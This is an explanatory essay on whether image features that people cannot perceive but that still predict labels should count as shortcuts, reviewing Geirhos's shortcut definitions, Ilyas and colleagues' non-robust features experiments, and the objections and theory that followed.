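# Are Predictive Features That People Cannot Perceive Shortcuts or Legitimate Signal?

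## The question and the two definitions of a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a pattern that lets a model give right answers without doing the task its designers intended. Researchers use the word for obvious cases, such as a program that recognizes cows by the grass under them, and also for patterns that people cannot see, but they disagree about whether it should apply to the invisible ones. Some of these invisible patterns still predict the right answer on new data, so they could also be called signal that people miss.

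A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. To train an image classifier, developers collect photographs, label each one ("cow", "container ship") and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. Because the algorithm adjusts the model only to match the labels, the model can come to depend on any quantity computed from the photograph that helps predict the label. Such a quantity is called a feature, and examples include the outline of an animal and the average colour of the bottom row of pixels.

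In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on pictures in which a person can see almost nothing. They started with ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and applied the Fourier transform, which splits an image into components by how quickly the pixel values change across it. Low frequencies carry overall shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry fine detail. The researchers removed the low frequencies, turned the rest back into images, and used these for both training and testing. The classifier named the right category for about half of the images it had not been trained on, compared with one in a thousand for random guessing. The remaining patterns were so faint that the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to show them in a figure.

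Has this classifier learned to recognise objects? Its score shows that it has learned something real about the photographs, but a person looking at the same input would see almost nothing that would help them identify the objects.

The experiment shows that a nearly invisible pattern can be enough for a classifier to work. Because Yin and colleagues had removed everything else from the images, it does not show that ordinary classifiers mainly depend on such patterns. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) reports that networks with access to the whole image use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. Newer image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use, differ considerably. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier on top of the encoder DINOv3 reached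 56.1% accuracy averaged over 11 datasets with only the high frequencies left, about two thirds of its score on intact images. With CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions, accuracy was 36.7%, about half the score on intact images. The filter in that test probably left some outlines that people could make out, so the results measure reliance on fine detail in general, visible or not.

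### Why a test score does not settle it

Developers usually test a classifier on photographs they held back from training. If they split one collection at random, the held-back photographs come from the same distribution as the rest, with the same cameras, places and photographers' habits. This is called an i.i.d. test, short for "independent and identically distributed". It can show that a model has merely memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a pattern running through the whole collection, because the held-back photographs contain that pattern too. Detecting that reliance requires a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given later, such as photographs from a new camera or a new hospital.

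*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Its example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to random guessing, because it had learned to tell stars from moons only by their position.

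At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No i.i.d. test can tell them apart. A test with shapes in random places rules out location, and a test with random sizes rules out pixel count. Geirhos and colleagues sort rules into nested sets. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass an i.i.d. test. Within that last group, the intended solution is the one that keeps working when the conditions change, and the rest are shortcuts.

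Under this scheme, someone has to say what the intended solution is, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this lies "in the eye of the beholder". The training data for the stars and moons do not specify that shape is the intended solution, although almost everyone would choose it. A designer who only wanted to sort pictures with this same layout could accept a model that used location. The model only has to withstand the intended shift, which is the range of changed conditions under which its designers want it to keep working. It cannot be expected to withstand every possible change. For example, testing a classifier on white noise after training it on photographs is a distribution shift, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that the test has no right answer.

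### Two definitions

On the shift-based definition, a shortcut is a feature that predicts well in training conditions but stops doing so under the intended shift. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts a version of this into symbols. Split the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and let $y$ be the answer. The spurious part is one for which

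$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{in deployment},$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "once we know". In training, the spurious part adds information about the answer that the core part lacks. In deployment it adds none. This is a little broader than the verbal definition, because a feature that still goes along with the answer in deployment, but only repeats what the core part already gives, also counts as spurious. Human eyesight appears nowhere in the formula.

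Under the perception-based definition, a shortcut is any predictive feature that a person would not or could not use for the same task. Researchers apply this definition more often than they state it formally. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), for example, reduces pictures of container ships and Siamese cats to the few frequencies that a network's answer depends on, and describes what is left as textures, shapes and colours that human observers would not use alone. The paper also reports failures that would matter under the other definition, such as a network labelling a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence. The two ideas often appear together like this, and in many cases the difference between them does not matter.

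Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examine how researchers justify the field's other common term, "spurious correlation", which in statistics means a correlation that is not causal. Very few of the 65 papers in their first round of reading relied on causal definitions. Instead, researchers called a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to unseen data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. Bell and Wang show that all four reasons can apply to a single failure. A network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position revealed the hospital, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, it misleads the network at a new hospital, no doctor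 would diagnose from it, and relying on it could harm a patient.

The complaints about generalisation and human-likeness correspond to the two definitions here. Defining shortcuts by relevance leads back to these two when the pattern is one nobody can see. Under the formal definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a model takes a shortcut when it relies on features outside the set relevant to the task. The paper's running example is a classifier that separates land birds from water birds. The background is spurious if the task is to judge by the bird, but if the task is to judge by the habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's features are spurious. This definition is sensible, but designers have no prior opinion about the relevance of a pattern they cannot see, so they would have to ask either whether it will generalise or whether a person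 would accept it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition.

### What "imperceptible" covers

People can miss a pattern for different reasons, so the perception-based definition covers several kinds of pattern. Some patterns vary too slightly or too finely from pixel to pixel for the eye to see, as in the filtered ImageNet pictures. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) examines another example, the differences between real and computer-generated pictures, which lie in high frequencies that people can hardly perceive but networks can use.

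People can see other patterns but do not recognise them as evidence of anything. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) worked with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories. They blanked out 95% of the pixels in each picture and kept the 5% that mattered most to a network's confidence. Networks trained on whole pictures classified the remaining pixels with 92% to 95% accuracy, about the same as before. Four people who tried 100 such pictures could see every remaining pixel but averaged 19%, where guessing gives 10% and people looking at whole pictures manage roughly 94%. Other networks did little better than the people. A second network of the same design, trained on the same data, got 26% on pixels chosen for the first. Whether a pattern is recognised therefore depends on the particular observer, human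 or not.

Whether people can perceive a feature is also a matter of degree. In one experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people saw eight pictures that looked like television static, each of which a network had classified as an object such as a robin or a centipede. When asked which picture best matched a given label, 81% of the participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Choosing from eight pictures is much easier than naming one without any options, but the result suggests that people pick up more from such images than they could put into words.

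People miss other patterns only because they lack the concept, and might see them if someone taught it to them. For example, a radiologist can see pneumonia in an X-ray where a new medical student sees only grey smudges. Nobody can tell from a single test whether a pattern is of this sort. Carter and colleagues gave their participants no training pictures, so we can't tell from the 19% result how they would have done with practice. To find out, someone has to try teaching people the concept, as researchers have done with chess grandmasters and concepts taken from a chess program. If the teaching works, people can use a feature that they couldn't use before, and the perception-based verdict on the model changes even though the model is the same.

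### Where the definitions disagree

Whether people can perceive a feature and whether it stays predictive under the intended shift are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The table uses the narrower version of the perception-based definition, which concerns what people *could* use.

| | Survives the intended shift | Fails under the intended shift |
|---|---|---|
| **People can perceive it** | The shape of a cow: not a shortcut on either definition | Grass under a cow: a shortcut on the shift-based definition only |
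| **People cannot perceive it** | Fine detail in the coat that every camera in use records: a shortcut on the perception-based definition only | A trace of image compression that goes with "cow" in one collection: a shortcut on both |

The compression trace is a realistic example. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that such traces, often invisible, can improve a classifier's accuracy when they line up with the right labels and reduce it when they line up with the wrong ones. The coat detail is hypothetical, and real candidates for its cell are harder to establish because we cannot tell from an i.i.d. score, like that of the filtered ImageNet classifier, which column a feature belongs in.

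The column also depends on which shift the designers care about. Yin and colleagues trained another classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with only the lowest frequencies removed, which pushed it towards finer detail. It was right on 94% of clean pictures and 88% of pictures with simulated fog, compared with 96% and 90% for an ordinary classifier. On pictures with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, it was right on 36%, compared with 54% for the ordinary classifier. The lean towards finer detail is therefore a serious weakness if the designers expect a faulty sensor, but it makes little difference if they expect fog.

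Grass is the standard example of a feature that everyone can see and that fails when conditions change. The example comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona, who ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger for *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). The tagger's top label for a cow in an alpine pasture was "cow", with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no animal. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, grass predicts "cow" both in training and in every i.i.d. test set drawn from those photographs.

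That evidence is a handful of pictures, but the paper's measurements come from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from ten camera sites mislabelled 19% of new animal pictures from those sites and 41% from sites not used in training, although the species were much the same. Beery and colleagues then cropped the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the background. The error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double, so the background cannot fully explain the gap. Lighting, viewing angle and type of camera also change from site to site.

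Results for recent models are similarly mixed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that railway tracks strongly prompt CLIP to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object in the picture is something else. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), masking the background lowered InternVL's accuracy in recognising objects from 91% to 76% but raised LLaVA's from 62% to 71%. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) cautions that CLIP models' lower accuracy on animals in unusual surroundings is not due solely to reliance on the background.

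On the shift-based definition, grass is a shortcut for anyone who wants to find cows wherever they stand. The perception-based verdict is less clear than the table suggests. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in the surroundings where they expect them, but that missing context harms people's answers much less than a network's. So people do use grass as a clue, but they would not call an animal a cow because of the grass alone. If a feature is legitimate whenever people could use it, grass is legitimate and the two definitions disagree. If it is legitimate only when people would be content to rely on it, grass is a shortcut and the definitions agree. The choice of definition then matters most for features that people cannot perceive but that still predict after the shift.

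## Training a classifier on perturbations people cannot see

The best-known evidence that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns people cannot see comes from research on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, computed to alter a model's output. For example, suppose a network correctly labels a picture "dog". A program can calculate how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would affect the network's output, adjust all the pixels at once to favour "frog", and repeat this many times while keeping the total change below a limit. People still see the same dog, but the network now labels the picture "frog".

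Many researchers treated this as a malfunction, caused by quirks of inputs with thousands of dimensions or by chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the network is often responding to real patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label on new photographs, not just on the training ones. On their account, a perturbation works by replacing patterns that predict "dog" with patterns that predict "frog". Most later arguments that imperceptible features are real signal start from this paper.

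### Useful features and robust features

The paper defines its terms for a task with two possible answers, written +1 and −1. It writes a feature as a function $f$ of the input $x$, rescaled so that across the data it has a mean of zero and a variance of one. For some $\rho > 0$, the feature is $\rho$-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

Here $y$ is the right answer for $x$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. If the feature tends to be positive when the answer is +1 and negative when it is −1, $y\cdot f(x)$ is usually positive, and so is its average. Because of the rescaling, the average cannot exceed 1.

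For some $\gamma > 0$, a feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging change allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is a change to the input, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the adversary may make to $x$, and $\inf$ is the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the robustness condition for every $\gamma$, including zero. Its average is therefore negative after the adversary's change, which means it points to the wrong answer more than to the right one.

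Researchers choose $\Delta$ to contain only changes too small for people to notice. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues allowed changes of length 0.5 at most. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (three colours for each of 32 × 32 pixels), and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those numbers. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each number by less than 1% of the brightness range. If a change that small reverses a feature while people go on giving the same answer, people were not basing their answer on that feature. A non-robust feature is therefore a shortcut under the perception-based definition, at least in the version based on what people *would* use. The formulas do not determine whether people could learn to use one.

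### An illustration with 400 weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple mathematical model in which a pattern predicts the answer almost perfectly, yet a tiny change can reverse the pattern. The numbers below are an illustration in the style of that model, not measurements of photographs.

Suppose that each input consists of 400 numbers. Each number varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0.2 when the label is +1 and −0.2 when the label is −1. The sign of a single number matches the label only about 58% of the time. Averaging all 400 cancels most of the random variation. The average still has a mean of 0.2 times the label, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. Its mean is therefore four standard deviations from zero, and its sign is wrong for only about one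 input in 30,000.

An adversary can shift every number by 0.4 against the label. This is less than half of each number's standard deviation, so the shift would be hard to spot in any one number. But all 400 shifts go the same way, so they do not cancel when the numbers are averaged. The mean of the average moves from 0.2 times the label to −0.2 times the label, and a classifier that uses the average is now wrong as often as it was right before. The usefulness $\rho$ of the rescaled average falls from about 0.97 to about −0.97.

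Tsipras and colleagues also include one strong clue, a number that equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Its usefulness is 0.9. A shift of 0.4 cannot change the sign of a number that is always +1 or −1, and it leaves a usefulness of 0.5, so this feature is robust. But a training procedure that rewards only accuracy will favour the average of the 400 weak clues, which is right far more than 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their model, any classifier that is right on at least 99% of unaltered inputs is right on at most 19% after the adversary has acted. More training examples would not help, because this limit follows from the distribution the examples are drawn from.

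*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) assumes a similar contrast between robust features, which are sparse and resist perturbation, and non-robust features, which are dense and vulnerable to it. In adversarial training, the training program perturbs each picture to fool the current network, then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed picture correctly. Li and Li prove that, under their assumptions, this strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones. Neither model establishes that photographs have this structure, which experiments would have to test.

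### Three altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues changed the training pictures but kept the ordinary training procedure. They used CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal categories into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

In one of their altered sets, the "robustified" set, they tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with a network that had gone through adversarial training, which discourages reliance on features that small changes can reverse. For each training picture, they recorded the numbers in the network's last internal layer, from which it computes its answer. They then took a different picture at random and altered it step by step until it produced nearly the same numbers. They gave the altered picture the original's label. Since the randomly chosen picture had no connection with that label, only the features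 that the robust network uses should predict it.

After ordinary training on the robustified CIFAR-10 pictures, a new network classified 85.4% of the normal test pictures correctly, and 48.2% when an adversary could change each picture by a length of 0.25. A network trained in the same way on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 4.5%. So ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if the training pictures lack certain features, which suggests that those features cause much of the weakness to adversarial changes. The method did not remove all of that weakness, though, and the adversarially trained network did better under the same attack, scoring 82.5%.

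As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the internal layer of an ordinary network. The resulting pictures tended to look like the random pictures they started from rather than the pictures that supplied their labels. A new network trained on them still classified 87.7% of normal test pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.8% under adversarial attack.

The researchers used the other two sets to test more directly whether invisible features are enough on their own. To build the random-label set, they picked a target class at random for each training picture, perturbed the picture until an ordinary network classified it as the target, and stored the result with the target as its label. One picture of a dog might be labeled "ship" and another "bird", so the labels look random to a person.

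For the permuted set, they moved every label one place along the list of classes. On CIFAR-10, this relabelled every dog as "frog" and every frog as "horse". They perturbed each picture towards its new label, as before. They then trained a new network from scratch on each altered set and tested it on unperturbed photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
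|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because the classes are very uneven. The nine classes cover 203 ImageNet categories, 118 of which are dog breeds, so unless the researchers balanced the test pictures, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. But the altered labels would not teach a network to do that, because the random targets are spread evenly over the classes and the permutation gives all the dogs some other label.

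*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), in which the paper's six authors reply to comments on their work, explains why these scores matter. Since the new networks did well on real photographs, the perturbations must contain something that predicts the labels of real photographs. If the perturbations had only exploited flaws in the original network, such as a heavy weight on a quantity unrelated to the label in real photographs, a new network trained on the perturbed pictures would have learned to use that quantity and failed on real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues add that they never meant to claim that every adversarial example arises from predictive features.

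### Why the permuted set is the stricter test

In the random-label set, the visible content of a picture does not help predict its label, because dogs appear under every label equally often. Learning the shape of a dog therefore neither helps nor hurts a new network. In the permuted set, the visible content predicts the training labels perfectly, but those labels never match what the pictures show. A network can fit that set by learning what dogs look like and labeling them "frog", but it will then also label the dogs in the test set "frog" and get nearly everything wrong. To do well on the test, it has to learn the invisible features even though easily visible ones would fit the training labels.

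Ilyas and colleagues tested how well the network had learned each rule by comparing its answers on the test pictures with both the correct labels and the shifted ones (such as "frog" for a dog). It gave the correct label, which matched the invisible features, for 43.7% of the pictures, and the shifted label, which matched the visible rule, for 16.2%. The network had therefore learned some of the visible rule, but it followed the invisible features more often.

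They also built a permuted set with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network, which should contain few non-robust features. A network trained on this set had the reverse result, giving the correct label for only 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted label for 65.5%. This makes it unlikely that permuted labels, or perturbed pictures in general, lead networks to the correct answers. For that to happen, the perturbations have to come from a network that uses non-robust features.

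The permuted set also deals with a weakness in the definitions. They count a feature as useful and non-robust if it is the sum of a useful, robust part, such as the shape of an ear, and a useless part that a small change can swing widely. A perturbation would reverse this sum by changing the useless part and leaving the ear as it was. In the permuted set, dogs' ears would then be paired with the label "frog", and a network trained on that set would get the test pictures wrong. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the real network did far better than chance, so such sums cannot explain its score.

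### Transfer between networks and the geometry of the data

An adversarial example computed for one network often fools other networks too, even if they have a different design and learned from different examples. This is called transfer. It makes sense if the photographs contain invisible features that many networks learn, but it is puzzling if perturbations exploit flaws specific to one network. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that transfer follows from their model, because any classifier trained on the model's data will use the weak clues, so shifting all of those clues against the label will fool it.

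Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea with five network designs. They trained each one on a permuted set whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. They also trained ordinary networks of each design and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the permuted set. Five designs are not many, but this is what we would expect if some designs learn the same invisible features as the ResNet-50 and others learn them less well. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that neither fool other networks nor teach a new network anything useful, which also fits this explanation.

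The paper also proves a theorem about a case simple enough to solve exactly. The data form two clouds, one for each answer, with centres on opposite sides of zero. Both clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely they spread in each direction. A classifier fitted to these clouds in effect measures distance relative to the data's spread, so a step in a narrow direction counts for more than an equal step in a wide one. The adversary uses ordinary (Euclidean) distance, so a step that is short by its measure can be long by the classifier's if the direction is narrow.

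Suppose that the adversary pays a price, set by a constant $C$, for making its perturbation larger. Ilyas and colleagues show that the extra loss it causes is

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d ,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If the total variance stays the same, this loss is smallest when $\Sigma$ is a multiple of $I$. The clouds are then round, and the two ways of measuring distance agree up to a constant factor. For example, with two dimensions and $C = 1$, variances of 2 and 2 give an extra loss of 6, while variances of 2.8 and 1.2 give about 36.

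In this setting, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the geometry of the data and the adversary's measure of a small change. People choose that measure so that changes they don't notice count as small, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Nothing in the data marks which features are robust, and a training procedure that rewards only accuracy doesn't favor features for being robust. The theorem covers data drawn from Gaussian distributions rather than photographs, so it makes this explanation plausible for real images but does not prove it.

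### Wallace's objection: the new network copies the old one

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several comments on the paper. One of them, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), describes the random-label and permuted experiments differently, as a case of model distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one from its outputs. The labels look wrong to people, but they are the original network's answers for the perturbed pictures, so they contain information about that network.

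To support this, Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which it labelled 63.1% of test pictures correctly. He then had it label all 50,000 training pictures and discarded the ones it got right, which left 18,768 unaltered but mislabelled pictures. A new network trained only on these labelled 49.7% of the test pictures correctly.

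In his other example, he trained a network to read handwritten digits from MNIST and then had it label Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The labels made no sense to a person; a dress was labelled "8", for instance. A new network trained only on the clothes and their digit labels correctly classified 91% of real handwritten digits.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these results but think the results support their own view. Their experiments also worked when the new network had a different design from the original, so the new network cannot simply have recovered the original's internal settings. It must have learned to use the same features, and it would have failed on real photographs if those features had been useless there. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in Wallace's CIFAR-10 experiment. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds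 with frogs and so label a horse on grass a "frog". A new network that learns from this mistake will also associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

They also argue that not every set of pictures labelled by a network is enough to copy that network. A new network learns nothing useful from Nakkiran's perturbed pictures, even though their labels match the original network's predictions.

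The two sides disagree more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. Wallace is right that the new network learns whatever the original network passes on, but the features are still real, because the original network learned them from correctly labelled photographs and the new one used them successfully on photographs that neither had seen. His experiments do show that good accuracy after training on wrong labels does not prove that the features are invisible. Anyone can see the green background in the frog example. To argue that people cannot see the features, Ilyas and colleagues need to rely on the limit on the size of the perturbations and rule out that the perturbations contain faint traces of visible features.

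### Goh's objection: visible features may leak in

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, another of the Distill comments, Goh (2019) tested for such traces. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can push the feature slightly towards the target class. In a simple example from Engstrom and colleagues, a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an adversary can change it by at most 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with the label before the attack. The attack then raises the feature by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog". This creates a weak correlation in the right direction, from which a network could learn that high values mean "cat".

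Goh measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by taking ten provably robust features from a simple linear classifier and training a new linear classifier that could use only those features. The new classifier was right on 23.5% of the normal test pictures after training on the random-label set, and on 6.81% after training on the permuted set. Guessing would be right on about 10%.

So some of the success of the random-label set probably comes from features that people can see. Goh compares his 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so visible features could account for a larger share than his comparison suggests. He also calls his figure a weak lower bound, since a deeper network could exploit robust features that a linear classifier misses. A result in the original paper also suggests that visible features contribute. Ilyas and colleagues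 built a random-label set with perturbations computed against a robust network, and a new network trained on it was still right on 25.2% of test pictures.

Goh found no leak in the permuted set and concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues reply that concern about leakage was one of their main reasons for building that set. In their example, every cat in such a set is labeled "dog". The attack may lower a robust cat feature from 1 to 0.9, but the feature still strongly indicates a cat, so learning to associate it with "dog" misleads the network. The permuted set's 43.7% is therefore better evidence for invisible features than the higher 63.3%.

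*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) raises a related doubt. It proposes that perturbations contain patterns that people could recognise, and that these partly explain how networks learn from apparently mislabelled pictures. If a perturbation towards "frog" contains a faint picture of part of a frog, people miss it only because it is faint. It would still be invisible at the strength used in the experiment, and a person looking at the training set would still think that it was mislabelled. But a tool that amplified the pattern could make it visible, which matters for the version of the perception-based definition that is based on what people *could* use.

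### Why networks can learn from perturbations

In 2019 nobody had a theory of how a network could learn a whole task from changes this small. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) provided one for a simple case. It considers a network with one hidden layer that chooses between two answers and is trained on nearly orthogonal inputs, meaning that no two have much in common. After long training, the network's decisions depend on a weighted sum of the training inputs, where each input counts positively or negatively according to its label. The most effective perturbation follows the direction of that sum, so every perturbation is a faint blend of all the training inputs, even though it looks like noise.

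A short calculation shows why a new network can recover this direction. Let $v$ be the direction of the original network's weighted sum, scaled to length one, and let $\epsilon$ be the size of the perturbation. To push an input $x_n$ towards a new label $y'_n$, which is +1 or −1, the adversary adds $\epsilon\, y'_n v$. When the new network trains on the result, the example contributes its label times its input:

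$$y'_n\,(x_n+\epsilon\, y'_n v)\ =\ y'_n x_n+\epsilon\, v ,$$

because $y'_n$ multiplied by itself is 1. The first term on the right is the picture with a random sign. Over many examples, these terms largely cancel. The second term is the same for every example, so the perturbations add up however small each one is. For test inputs that slightly resemble many of the training inputs, Kumano and colleagues show that the perturbations outweigh the pictures by a factor that grows at least like the square root of the number of examples. The exceptions are test inputs that closely resemble a few particular training examples, and test sets usually contain few of those.

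The theory fits the random-label set well but the permuted set less well. In the two-class version of the permuted set, every example has the opposite of its true label, so the effects of the images themselves no longer cancel out and push the new network away from the correct answers. To cover this case, Kumano and colleagues have to assume that ordinary classifiers rely mostly on non-robust features. They cite experimental support, but this assumption is close to what the permuted set was supposed to demonstrate.

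*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the same researchers' earlier requirement that inputs have little in common. It allows any distribution of data but requires a very wide network, whose internal settings hardly move during training. A perturbation is again roughly a weighted sum of the training examples. The paper proves that the new network will very probably agree with the original about an input if that input lies far enough from the decision boundaries of two simpler functions that approximate the networks, and if those functions classify it the same way. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values, although networks about 100 units wide were enough in tests on artificial Gaussian data. The paper also reports that practical networks trained only on mislabelled, perturbed pictures have reached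 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 92% on MNIST and 54% on Fashion-MNIST.

These theorems concern agreement between the two networks, so the new one will rely on whatever the original relies on, useful or useless. To this extent they support Wallace's description. They also do not depend on whether the features are robust, a question Kumano and colleagues explicitly set aside in their earlier paper. A weighted sum of training pictures can contain visible shapes as well as fine patterns. The theory thus explains how tiny perturbations can teach a network a task, but the evidence that people cannot see what the perturbations teach still comes from the permuted set.

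*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that if perturbations are computed in a single step and keep their labels, a flat boundary can separate them by label. This holds even when the perturbations come from a two-layer network with nearly random settings, which has learned almost nothing about the world. A new network's success in fitting perturbations is therefore weak evidence that they contain real signal, and only its accuracy on real photographs can show that they do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not, so a perturbation's ability to fool a network is not enough evidence of real signal either.

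### New pictures from the same source, and changed conditions

The result on the permuted set is strong evidence that CIFAR-10 contains features that people do not use and that predict the label on new pictures. But this was an i.i.d. test, so it does not show whether the features come from the texture of fur or from something peculiar to how people took and shrank the dataset's pictures. Ilyas and colleagues ran one check under a mild shift, using CIFAR-10.1, a later test set whose pictures differ somewhat from the originals. The network trained on the permuted set was right on 44% of these pictures, compared with 43.7% on the usual test, and the one trained on the random-label set was right on 55%, compared with 63.3%. The features evidently do not depend on the exact original test set, but this shift is much milder than a change to a new type of camera.

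Even on an i.i.d. test set, a feature's usefulness is an average over many images, so a useful feature can still mislead a model on some of them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard models.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut under the shift-based criterion also depends on whether the designers expect an adversary. If the model must withstand deliberate perturbations, every non-robust feature is a shortcut, because by definition its link to the label reverses under them. Otherwise, that reversal is irrelevant, and what matters is how the feature holds up under the changes that occur in use. Engstrom and colleagues agree that small perturbations are a very small part of what people want models to withstand.

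Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images. They averaged accuracy over the classes so that common classes would not dominate. On new images from the same collection, the networks trained only on perturbations reached 59% for tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. They used only random labels, so Goh's objection applies, and some of this accuracy may come from leaked robust features.

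They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on unaltered test images and on images with artificial changes such as blur, noise, compression and different contrast. On tissue slides, the ordinary network's score fell from 89% on unaltered images to 25% on altered ones, while the adversarially trained network's fell from 76% to 46%. On the OctMNIST collection, the ordinary network fell from 83% to 28% and the adversarially trained one from 73% to 61%. The adversarially trained network did best on altered images in four of the five collections, but not on the pneumonia X-rays.

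Mouton and colleagues believe that reliance on non-robust features explains these falls, but adversarial training may change a network in other ways too. They note that they did not train the ordinary networks to cope with blur or noise, which might have narrowed the gap, or test images from independent sources. Their results still suggest that, under the shift-based definition, the same features can be shortcuts in one setting and legitimate signal in another. Where image quality will vary as it did in their tests, most of these collections seem to contain non-robust features that are shortcuts. Where the images will stay like the training images, discouraging a network from using such features lowers its accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points.

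## Whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the network

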